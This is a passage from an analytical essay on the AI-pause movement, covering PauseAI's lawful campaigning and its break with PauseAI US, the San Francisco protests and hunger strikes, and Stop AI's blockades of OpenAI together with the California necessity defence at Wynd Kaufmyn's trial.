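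The words "not lifted before" would allow governments to lift the prohibition once both conditions were met, but would not require them to. People who want a permanent ban can therefore sign without contradicting themselves, as can people who want a pause until the conditions are met.

This breadth also drew complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collected reactions to it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A reader of that post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and wanted developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level instead.

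Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected to the conditions more than to the prohibition. He said he would have stayed silent if the sentence had just said that people should never build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the clause was there to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz thought Ball would have objected either way. Still, Ball had a point about research, because a rule that nobody may build superintelligence until it is safe requires someone to decide which experiments leading up to it are allowed, while a permanent ban can leave more distant research alone.

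Polling suggests that a conditional ban could attract more supporters than a permanent one. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults surveyed thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said "never", which leaves about 34% who would accept it once it was safe. For AI at the level of human experts, only 17% said "never" and 40% said "not until safe". A conditional ban can appeal to both groups, because the people who say "never" get what they want for as long as the conditions are unmet. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so an independent poll would be useful.

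### Compromises

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, it would ban superintelligence permanently but pause advanced AI only until a new federal agency had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

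The pause in the bill could be short, since it would end once the agency had working rules, even if no one had solved the control problem. The ban is wider than its name suggests because it covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and it might even cover models already on sale, depending on how the agency interpreted it.

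Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some of its supporters work at AI companies, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That is a reason for a long halt rather than a permanent one.

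PauseAI could more easily accept a law like this. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say PauseAI would back a better means if one emerged. They want their supporters to be useful to "any serious safety policy". There are limits to what PauseAI would accept, since it thinks a national pause, or a badly enforced international one, might be worse than none.

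Stop AI could accept a ban that covered only one country or only superintelligence as a first step, because it could ask for the rest later. It would find it harder to accept an agency with the power to approve superintelligence, since it thinks every approval would be a mistake. But even if s = 0, as Stop AI believes, a pause is better than the present situation, in which companies need nobody's approval. Stop AI therefore has a reason to support a pause whenever it can't get a permanent ban.

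### Who ends the halt

PauseAI would let an international agency decide whether development could resume. The Statement would leave that decision to scientists and the public, but it doesn't name anyone to judge whether there was a consensus. Stop AI wants a permanent ban that nobody would have the authority to lift.

The best argument for a pause is that governments would give up the benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines and economic growth, only temporarily. That should make them more willing to join a treaty. If researchers found a way to make advanced AI safe, nobody would have to overturn a ban that a movement had sworn never to change.

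Stop AI can answer that the prospect of approval creates pressure to approve too early. Companies that expected to resume would keep their staff and lobbyists, and would have much to gain from a favourable ruling. They could also try to sway public opinion. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI", or people would not let it be built.

If an agency reviewed one unsafe system a year and had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 30 years would be about 26%. To keep that total at the 1% used in the model, the agency could wrongly approve only about one in 3,000 unsafe systems. The agency could reconsider a refusal the following year, but it could not undo the harm if it approved a superintelligence that killed everyone.

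Under a permanent ban, companies could still apply this pressure by lobbying for repeal, but they would have to persuade legislatures in public instead of a small body of experts. Investors would also have less reason to keep funding the companies, because there would be no approval to wait for. PauseAI could add some of the same protection to its proposal by requiring national legislatures to confirm the agency's decision to end the pause. The veto it now proposes for a coalition of countries applies to deploying a superhuman AI, which a developer would already have trained by then.

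## PauseAI's lawful campaign and its break with PauseAI US

PauseAI thinks most politicians have no reason to start a pause. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a policy expert briefing a member of the European Parliament. The member more or less believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but she does nothing, because acting would mean opposing a growing industry and none of her constituents write to her about it. PauseAI encountered a similar case in Brussels in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. The group campaigns lawfully to build that support.

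### From letters to a treaty

Da Rui and Fournes think a treaty needs five things:

- voters who care visibly enough that signing would help a leader politically;
- agreement among experts and other influential people that a pause is the responsible choice;
- several powerful governments that want a treaty enough to make staying out unattractive;
- a finished plan for enforcing it;
- an organisation that can turn a sudden event into political action.

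PauseAI leaves the expert agreement and the enforcement plan mostly to scientists and to policy organisations such as MIRI. It works on the rest through national chapters and local groups, whose volunteers write to politicians, ask for meetings and follow up. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI volunteer says that one letter from a Tasmanian member was enough to get an offer of a meeting with an MP.

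Supporters with less time can use Activoice, an online tool, to send a personalised email to their representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes say the emails don't need to be eloquent, because representatives look at how many people write and how much effort they made. By that reasoning, though, a one-minute email should count for much less than one that takes an evening.

Protests also show politicians how many people care. PauseAI says even small protests get good press coverage because the subject is new. Meindertsma, the founder, has said volunteers' quiet lobbying produced most of the group's results. At training events called PauseCon, experienced organisers teach volunteers to lobby and run local groups, and the volunteers are then supposed to train others.

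The movement is still small. In September 2025 PauseAI had just over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. By mid-2026 it had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years.

PauseAI's British chapter says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and it hopes one day to bring a million people to Westminster. At that rate, growing from the 300 who marched in London in February 2026 to a million would take almost twelve doublings, or nearly seven years, and many people in PauseAI expect AGI sooner than that.

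PauseAI therefore counts on a shock. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who use it for a sudden surge of public participation that briefly makes politically impossible changes possible. A movement can use such a moment only if it has already trained organisers and made contacts.

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its new Fable model for nearly three weeks, without a mass movement pushing it to act. When a reader raised this, Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never move without public pressure. The narrower claim is that an international pause goes against both a powerful industry and governments' wish for supremacy, and that one executive can undo another's overnight decision just as quickly. Fable's quick return fits that claim. Still, a few well-placed officials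 might be able to start a pause, with public support needed mainly to keep it going.

Some AI policy professionals would rather PauseAI stayed away. In the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, one of them compared policy to a team sport in which the volunteers are dead weight because others must guard against their well-meant mistakes. Another participant replied that none of the professionals were trying to score.

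### What the campaign has obtained

PauseAI's clearest success came in its campaign against Google DeepMind. In June 2025 the group held its biggest protest up to then outside the company's London office, accusing it of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies had made to governments the year before. More than 50 volunteers were in London at the time for the first PauseCon. In August the British chapter followed up with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty politicians from more than ten parties signed it at first, and the chapter later counted 63.

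TIME covered the letter and established that Google had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major version, Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests that the letter helped, but Google may have had other reasons. Early access also fell far short of a pause, since Google went on to release the more powerful model.

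Several of the politicians who signed spoke that December in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that the British chapter had proposed. The chapter sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, where MPs can discuss a subject but cannot pass a law.

In February 2026 PauseAI took about eighty people from fifteen countries to Brussels for another PauseCon. They demonstrated outside the European Parliament, asking the EU to open negotiations for a treaty, and held a conference inside it with a keynote by Stuart Russell. Eight MEPs came, about 1% of the Parliament. One of them, Brando Benifei, had helped to steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament. According to da Rui and Fournes, he suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional restrictions on developing models above certain capability thresholds.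 This is closer to a pause than anything Google conceded, but it is only one politician's suggestion.

Later that month PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI already does. The marchers went from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta and demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly back a pause. PauseAI announced a turnout of around 500, while da Rui and Fournes later gave 300. The lower number is probably more accurate, because they were writing to attract donors and had no reason to understate the turnout. PauseAI considers the march the largest protest about AI safety up to that time.

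The BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the march, and newspapers in several countries used pictures of its placards. Da Rui and Fournes write that at an assembly afterwards, people who had come because of present-day harms agreed to demand a pause. Their agreement matters to PauseAI because many of its recruits have similar motives. An Australian organiser estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances.

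PauseAI volunteers were among the many people who contacted US senators in 2025 about a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. That margin was too large for the volunteers to have decided the result, although public opposition may have helped widen it.

PauseAI US ran its own PauseCon in Washington in April 2026. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by a participant, describes sign-making, lobbying training, meetings with congressional offices and a protest. Local organisers told the others about running stalls at festivals and returning repeatedly to the same representatives. The participant found the strategy more reasonable than expected and left more inclined to support it.

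PauseAI US thinks it can be useful without winning a treaty. It expects to do the most good by widening the range of ideas that politicians take seriously, so that milder safety laws become easier to pass. This makes the effect of the Washington meetings hard to judge. Sanders and Casar proposed their bill to pause advanced AI five months later, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

### The rules that volunteers accept

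Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest accepts PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*. Protesters promise to obey all applicable laws and to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. They also promise to report anyone who breaks the code.

The code's rule on non-violence also forbids verbal aggression, and another rule forbids derogatory remarks about anyone, including bystanders and the police. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, which applies to its events and online spaces, tells members to "Critique ideas, not people" and bans name-calling and singling people out for ridicule. Penalties range from a quiet conversation to a permanent ban.

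PauseAI's *Values* justifies this politeness on practical grounds. People often dismiss the group's concerns as crazy, so members must take extra care not to look crazy. Members also keep out of party politics and may use AI in their work, partly because the group doesn't want them competing over who is purest. Da Rui and Fournes list five ways the movement could fail and call only one, an association with violence, potentially catastrophic. They accept that a movement needs rebels who force a subject onto the agenda from the margins, but they don't want PauseAI to take that role.

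PauseAI enforces the rules on its chapters by controlling who can use its name. A new local group needs approval to use it, and the global organisation can revoke a chapter's licence. PauseAI US is independent, however, which appears to have left PauseAI with no easy way to take the name back.

The rules allow drastic protest if it is legal. When Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. PauseAI told its supporters that it was not behind the strikes, but expressed "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to do uncomfortable things to warn the public.

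### The break with PauseAI US

Holly Elmore turned away the future founders of Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to break the law. In the summer of 2026, PauseAI disowned her over how she talked about people. Fournes told supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership." He endorsed pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which he said were incompatible with PauseAI's commitment to non-violence. He argued that the group could not win by vilifying people it was trying to bring into talks. He also thought that many people working on AI safety were starting to favour a pause, and he wanted to make it easy for them to change their minds.

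PauseAI had already taken this position after attacks on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and on his home. *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which PauseAI published then, called personal attacks unethical, whether or not they helped the cause.

Money may also have contributed to the break. Da Rui and Fournes had told donors that PauseAI's funds would run out in October 2026. They said very little about PauseAI US in their appeal, and one reader thought donors deserved a much fuller account of the relationship.

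Elmore thinks politeness is part of the problem. That summer she wrote on X that nobody should work for the AI companies, defend them, or stay friends with people whose interests lay in humanity losing its power or its existence. She added that this was not something to "be nice about and discuss over tea". She has argued that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She also thinks calling people out brings in donations and recruits.

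Elmore is also angry at people who share her fears about AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety researchers belong to it. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore says she was one of its leaders for a decade and lost a job and a community she loved because she campaigned for a pause. She stopped commenting on the movement's forum after its moderators reprimanded her for being upset that many of the forum's readers were "the problem".

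Readers of the email disagreed about whether PauseAI had given a good reason for cutting ties. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it had legitimate grounds, and said that in its position he would probably change its name to separate the two groups. Others thought it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence. Governments have to decide whether to trust a company's promises, and a leader's record of keeping promises is evidence about character as well as conduct.

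PauseAI itself has trouble keeping to the distinction. Its campaign against Google DeepMind kept to it, because it accused the company of breaking particular promises. But da Rui and Fournes write that some people in companies and governments are "just reckless" and prepared to gamble everyone's lives, which is also a judgement about character, even though they name nobody.

One dispute was over a blog post in which Elmore imagined a disaster turning the public against AI and asked what should happen to those responsible. She pointed out that defendants at the Nuremberg trials had also argued that they had broken no existing law. Some readers took this as a call for retroactive punishment. Others answered that a society holds criminal trials so that people don't resort to violence. Asking for a trial is not a call for violence, but it may still be bad strategy, because a researcher who expects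 to be prosecuted after a pause has a strong reason to oppose one.

The disagreement is partly about why people leave AI companies. PauseAI's approach makes sense if employees are more likely to quit and speak out when they expect a welcome, and Elmore's makes sense if they are more likely to do so when they feel ashamed of their work. Neither side has offered much evidence. One member did say they had hesitated to join PauseAI's British chapter because they believed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's manner.

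PauseAI US, like PauseAI, asks for a treaty, and it makes its volunteers promise to obey the law. Its quarrel with PauseAI was over how confrontational to be, not over whether a halt should be temporary or whether to break the law, the two issues that separate PauseAI from Stop AI. Some readers thought the movement could use both styles because a harsh group can make a polite one look reasonable, a version of the radical flank effect.

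### The San Francisco protests of 2026

Trazzi, one of the London hunger strikers, later organised marches in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. A different organisation held the October protest, which was a stationary rally.

| Date | Organiser | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Stop the AI Race | A public commitment by company heads to a conditional global pause | Dozens |
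| 11 July | Apparently Stop the AI Race | An end to the race to build the most powerful AI | Hundreds |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules | About two dozen |

In March the marchers walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI. Stop The AI Race promised a non-violent march and wanted the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing if the others did too, with independent auditors checking compliance. It thought Hassabis had already taken the first step. A conditional promise is easy to make because no company has to stop alone, but the same condition means that a single refusal can leave all the other promises without effect.

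*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of protesters at what Trazzi called the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Both could be true, since earlier American protests were small. The July march was clearly larger. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) has photographs of hundreds of people marching from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One banner read "STOP THE AI RACE" and another "PAUSE AI".

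The clearest link with Stop AI is its co-founder Reichstadter, who took part in the March protest, according to Futurism. He marched beside people who wanted a conditional pause, although he had spent much of the previous two years campaigning for a permanent ban. But Stop AI had removed him in 2025, so his presence doesn't show that the group supported the march. It is unclear whether Stop AI took part in any of the three protests as an organisation. Its members could have joined without giving up their demand for a permanent ban, since a slogan like "Stop the AI race" doesn't specify how long a halt should last.

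In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay suggesting that the industry improve its models more slowly. *Politicians to Humanity* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both supported it. The protesters had gone to see all three company heads in March. The executives' support for a slowdown was a step towards what the protesters had wanted, but it wasn't the commitment they had asked for, and the politicians who could have enforced a slowdown said "not yet". The protests probably weren't the immediate cause of Amodei's essay, which came days after a former Anthropic employee had caused a public outcry by warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

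Fournes saw this as the opening PauseAI had been preparing for, and urged people who work on AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. Fournes suggested asking Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and asking the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to convene a summit, but admitted that the organisations doing this work were short of people. The shortage supports PauseAI's argument that a movement must build capacity in advance, but also suggests that PauseAI had not yet built enough.

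Trazzi responded by calling another march, from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall. Because the federal government had not acted, the marchers would ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in San Francisco. The city could at most disrupt work in the companies' local offices, since they train their models in data centres elsewhere and could move their staff as well.

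The October rally was part of a walkout in 50 American cities. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, was a new group founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. The signs in San Francisco were about the power of technology companies and data centres' water use. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that about two dozen people attended, including Max Blair of Stop the AI Race, who gave a speech. The low turnout is only weak evidence that interest had faded since July, because the rally was on a Tuesday and the July march was on a Saturday.

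## Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI and the criminal trial

Volunteers at PauseAI protests promise to obey the law, while Stop AI's founders planned to break it in front of the police and then justify their actions to a jury.

### The plan of October 2024

Remmelt Ellen announced the sit-in for noon on 21 October 2024 at the gate of OpenAI's office at 575 Florida Street in San Francisco. Kirchner and Reichstadter planned to return after each arrest until a court held them in custody, and then to plead necessity at trial.

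Stop AI said that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading AI companies' offices and data centres. Ellen thought a few people at a gate could only be a nuisance to OpenAI and get the public's attention, and that stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict the companies' data, labour, hardware and products. Ellen's view was more realistic, since the companies train their models away from their offices and engineers who can't get into the office can usually work from home.

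The trial was at least as important to the plan as the sit-in. Ellen hoped that a successful necessity defence would give the activists "legal freedom to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances" until the company stopped causing harm. But a jury's acquittal doesn't bind any other court. If the activists had blocked the entrances again, the police could have arrested them and another jury could have convicted them.

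Appeal courts make the rulings that other judges have to follow, and prosecutors can't appeal against an acquittal. A conviction might therefore have helped the activists more, legally, than an acquittal, if an appeal court had then overturned it because the trial judge had wrongly kept their defence from the jury.

### From the road to the front doors

Kirchner and Reichstadter had blocked OpenAI twice by then. Stop AI gave the dates of the 2024 blockades in a notice inviting supporters to the two men's trial.

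| Date | Place | What the activists blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 1515 3rd Street | The road in front of OpenAI |
| 24 September 2024 | 575 Florida Street | The entrance |
| 21 October 2024 | 575 Florida Street | The entrance |
| 22 February 2025 | OpenAI's headquarters on 3rd Street | The front doors, with a chain and a lock |

There may have been other blockades, since Reichstadter later spoke of blocking OpenAI's doors "from October to February". Even so, this was far from the continuous obstruction the plan called for. The criminal case also moved more slowly than the group had hoped. According to the notice, the trial would start on 6 January 2025 but would probably be postponed to later that month. The two men were still waiting for it in December.

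The blockade of 22 February 2025 led to the first trial. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist groups criminal trial* reports that it took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. Stop AI had announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that, alongside the group's usual demands, there were calls for a further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

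Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock the doors, and invited anyone who objected to OpenAI's work to join. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives", wording close to that of the legal defence he planned to use. He then put a steel chain through the handles of the front door, locked it, and sat down in front with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn.

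OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS* (2026), the officers told them they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the officers issued citations and cut the chain from the door. FOX LA, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests for trespassing.

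On the pavement, the protesters would have kept their bullhorn, signs and audience and lost only the obstruction, which achieved little at a closed office. The obstruction may have affected a few people, because ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an article on an Israeli news site, says that the police also wanted the group to let employees into the building. Refusing the offer still made sense because the plan required the protesters to get arrested and reach a jury. But the refusal also gave the prosecution a simple example of a legal alternative.

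### Hunger strikes in San Francisco and London

Reichstadter's best-known protest was legal. In September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. His statement, which a forum user reposted as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, began by saying that "we are in an emergency". He said that people were already using AI to do serious harm, and that experts were warning that extremely powerful AI could destroy life on Earth. On the ninth day he told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that no AI company had a right to endanger his life and his family's.

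Reichstadter wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the risk to human existence, and call for an end to the development of advanced AI. Amodei had arguably acknowledged the risk already by signing the 2023 statement on extinction, but he did not respond to Reichstadter. Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days because, he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London in support of Reichstadter. Trazzi's statement, posted as *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, repeats much of Reichstadter's wording. He called on the company's management, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race to more powerful general AI. His concrete request was for Demis Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models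 if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so.

The London strikers' request was much easier to grant than Reichstadter's, for the same reason as the conditional promise that Trazzi's marchers asked for in March 2026. If Amodei had called for an end to AI development, he would have had trouble explaining why his own company was continuing it. The two requests also roughly match the two groups' positions. Reichstadter, like Stop AI, attached no condition, while the London strikers made a request that a supporter of a pause could accept.

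The London strike ended before Reichstadter's. Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025), while Sheremet continued for a time.

Another hunger strike began outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that Elliot Callender wants the company to stop working on recursive self-improvement. That month Anthropic had disclosed, in a filing for its stock market listing, that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions. A second person joined on the second day, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

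Callender listed eight conditions and said that meeting any one would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The demands Davis describes vary widely in how much Anthropic would have to change. Callender asks Anthropic to stop training and developing AI, to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, and to attach a message headed "AI might kill everyone" to all its products. If the message alone would end the strike, Anthropic could end it without slowing its research. Callender also planned to end the strike if certain health measures fell too low.

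The demand for treaty lobbying is much closer to PauseAI's programme than to Stop AI's, although Callender used one of Reichstadter's methods. It is unclear whether Callender has any connection with Stop AI.

### The subpoena and the other defendants

While Reichstadter was on hunger strike, he, Kirchner and Kaufmyn were still awaiting trial. Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years and had protested for decades, including against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America. The three openly admitted obstructing OpenAI's business. They told KQED that they were going to court to raise awareness, and Stop AI said that for the first time in history, a jury of ordinary people would consider the threat of extinction from AI.

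In November 2025, a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena, an order to testify, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The incident made national news. Reichstadter hoped that Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge. A judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it when her trial began, and said that calling Altman would be appropriate if the court allowed the necessity defence. She could have explained her fears without his testimony, because he had already said publicly that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us". Kaufmyn quoted him when explaining why she blocked the doors.

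On 3 December, Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI. Police arrested him there the next day for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away. He was in jail without bond on 5 December, the original trial date. The court had by then moved the trial to 29 January.

This was probably the closest anyone came to carrying out the 2024 plan, in which activists would keep returning until a court held them. But Stop AI says Reichstadter had left the group by then. His arrest also showed a weakness in the plan. Once a judge had ordered him to stay away from OpenAI, he could be breaking the order just by going there, even if he didn't block anything.

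Kirchner missed the hearing on 21 November, so Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest, and he has since disappeared. Reichstadter was free again by the time of Kaufmyn's trial and spoke beside her at the press conference before it. Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated with Stop AI. Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. There appears to have been no verdict against Kirchner or Reichstadter by late 2026.

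### Kaufmyn's conviction and jailing

On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four charges:

- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse at a riot.

The name of the last offence makes her conduct sound worse than it was. The California law also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police tell them to leave, and prosecutors described a sit-in with no violence.

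According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment protects free speech and assembly, and California's law on interfering with a business exempts constitutionally protected activity. The dismissal would leave three convictions, including one for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business.

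On 22 June Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day inside counted as two. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the order to stay away. Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail, and before the trial she had guessed she would get about 30 days.

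She was due to begin her sentence on 14 August. In a recording from San Francisco County Jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said that AI systems would eventually take control and might kill everyone. She also said AI was fuelling surveillance and the war in Gaza, taking people's jobs, and causing suicides and mass shootings. Democracy Now! introduced her as the person believed to be the first jailed for protesting against the development of AI. But Reichstadter had been jailed in San Francisco eight months earlier for returning to OpenAI, so it is safer to call her the first person known to have served a sentence for such a protest.

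District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety "as a means to an end". This seems exaggerated, since the evidence her office described was a chained door and a refusal to move a few feet, although chaining a door can be dangerous if people inside need to get out. Kaufmyn also exaggerated when she said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". A juror who agreed with her about extinction could still have found her guilty if they thought blocking a closed office would do nothing to prevent it.

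### California's necessity defence

The usual example of necessity is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The standard instruction that California judges give to juries has six elements:

- the defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
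- she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
- a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed this too;
- she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A defendant who claims necessity must show only that every element of that defense is more likely than not to be true.

#### Imminent danger

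Courts generally take an emergency to mean an imminent danger. Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". That is very soon for human extinction, but it is much less immediate than the danger from a blizzard, and a legislature can pass a law in a year.

Stop AI's allies describe the danger as more immediate. At the press conference before the trial, the AI researcher David Krueger said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". That implies an immediate threat, but nobody argued that OpenAI's models could have killed everyone that weekend in February 2025. Reichstadter compared humanity to someone being pushed towards the edge of a cliff when nobody knows how close the edge is. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is a weaker argument in court,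 because a defendant can't prove an emergency by pointing out that nobody knows when it will arrive.

Kaufmyn could reply that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. If a ship has a leak that will sink it in a week, and tonight is its last night near a harbour, the crew has an emergency tonight. Stop AI expects AGI to turn quickly into superintelligence, so its deadline is the creation of AGI, not the first deaths. This is a sound argument for early action, and probably her best on this element, but she would also have had to show that the deadline was very close on 22 February 2025. She could not rely on everyone in her own group for that, because Ellen had written in the post about the 2024 sit-in that predictions of AGI within a year made "no sense".

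The argument that AGI can never be made safe would have been even less help. Forrest Landry thought extinction could take up to 500 years, which is hardly an emergency. The defence also doesn't require believing that the danger is permanent. Someone who wanted a five-year pause and thought OpenAI was months from disaster would have had a stronger case on this element than someone who wanted a permanent ban and expected disaster in a century.

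Ellen had anticipated the problem and wanted the defendants to testify about harm that was already happening, including disinformation and deepfakes. This deals with the timing but makes it harder to show that the blockade was necessary. Kaufmyn would have had to explain which fake video or lost job she was preventing by sitting in front of the office while people everywhere could still use ChatGPT.

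#### Legal alternatives

The police offered Kaufmyn a legal alternative a few feet away, and there were others. By February 2025, PauseAI had been campaigning lawfully for almost two years for a pause that, while it lasted, would have prevented the danger she feared. That campaign counts against her because it shows that people with the same fear had found legal ways to act on it.

Her plans after the trial count against her too. She said Stop AI had begun demonstrating outside City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", and that she hoped to win over the city's supervisors. She could have tried this before blocking the doors. Reichstadter's hunger strike later showed that even a drastic protest could be legal.

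The defence can answer that a legal alternative must also be adequate. PauseAI had not obtained any binding limit on AI development by February 2025, and it still hasn't obtained a pause. The Supreme Court of Washington State accepted a similar argument in 2021, when it allowed George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked a railway line to protest against coal and oil trains, to present a necessity defence to a jury. The court allowed this because he had evidence that he had tried legal methods for years and they had failed.

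A federal appeals court took a much stricter view in *United States v. Schoon* in 1991. Protesters had obstructed an Arizona tax office because they objected to American aid to El Salvador. The court ruled that people who break one law to protest against another law or policy can never use the defence, since they can always try to persuade Congress to change it. Kaufmyn would fail this test, because she was not protesting against the trespass law. Neither decision binds a California state court.

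The rule in *Schoon* seems too strict for a real emergency, since the harm may occur before Congress can act. If the blockade had physically stopped a dangerous training run, Kaufmyn could have argued that a letter to a senator would not have worked in time. But the defendants described the blockade and the trial mainly as ways to get attention. There are many legal ways to do that, so the blockade does not seem to have been necessary.

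#### The greater danger

Trespassing at a closed office is trivial compared with human extinction, and simple arithmetic seems to support the activists' case. Stop AI's figure for the chance that AGI would cause extinction is 19%. If a blockade postponed AGI by one minute, each of the world's 8 billion people would have a 19% chance of living a minute longer. The expected gain would be about 1.5 billion minutes, or 2,900 years, of human life.

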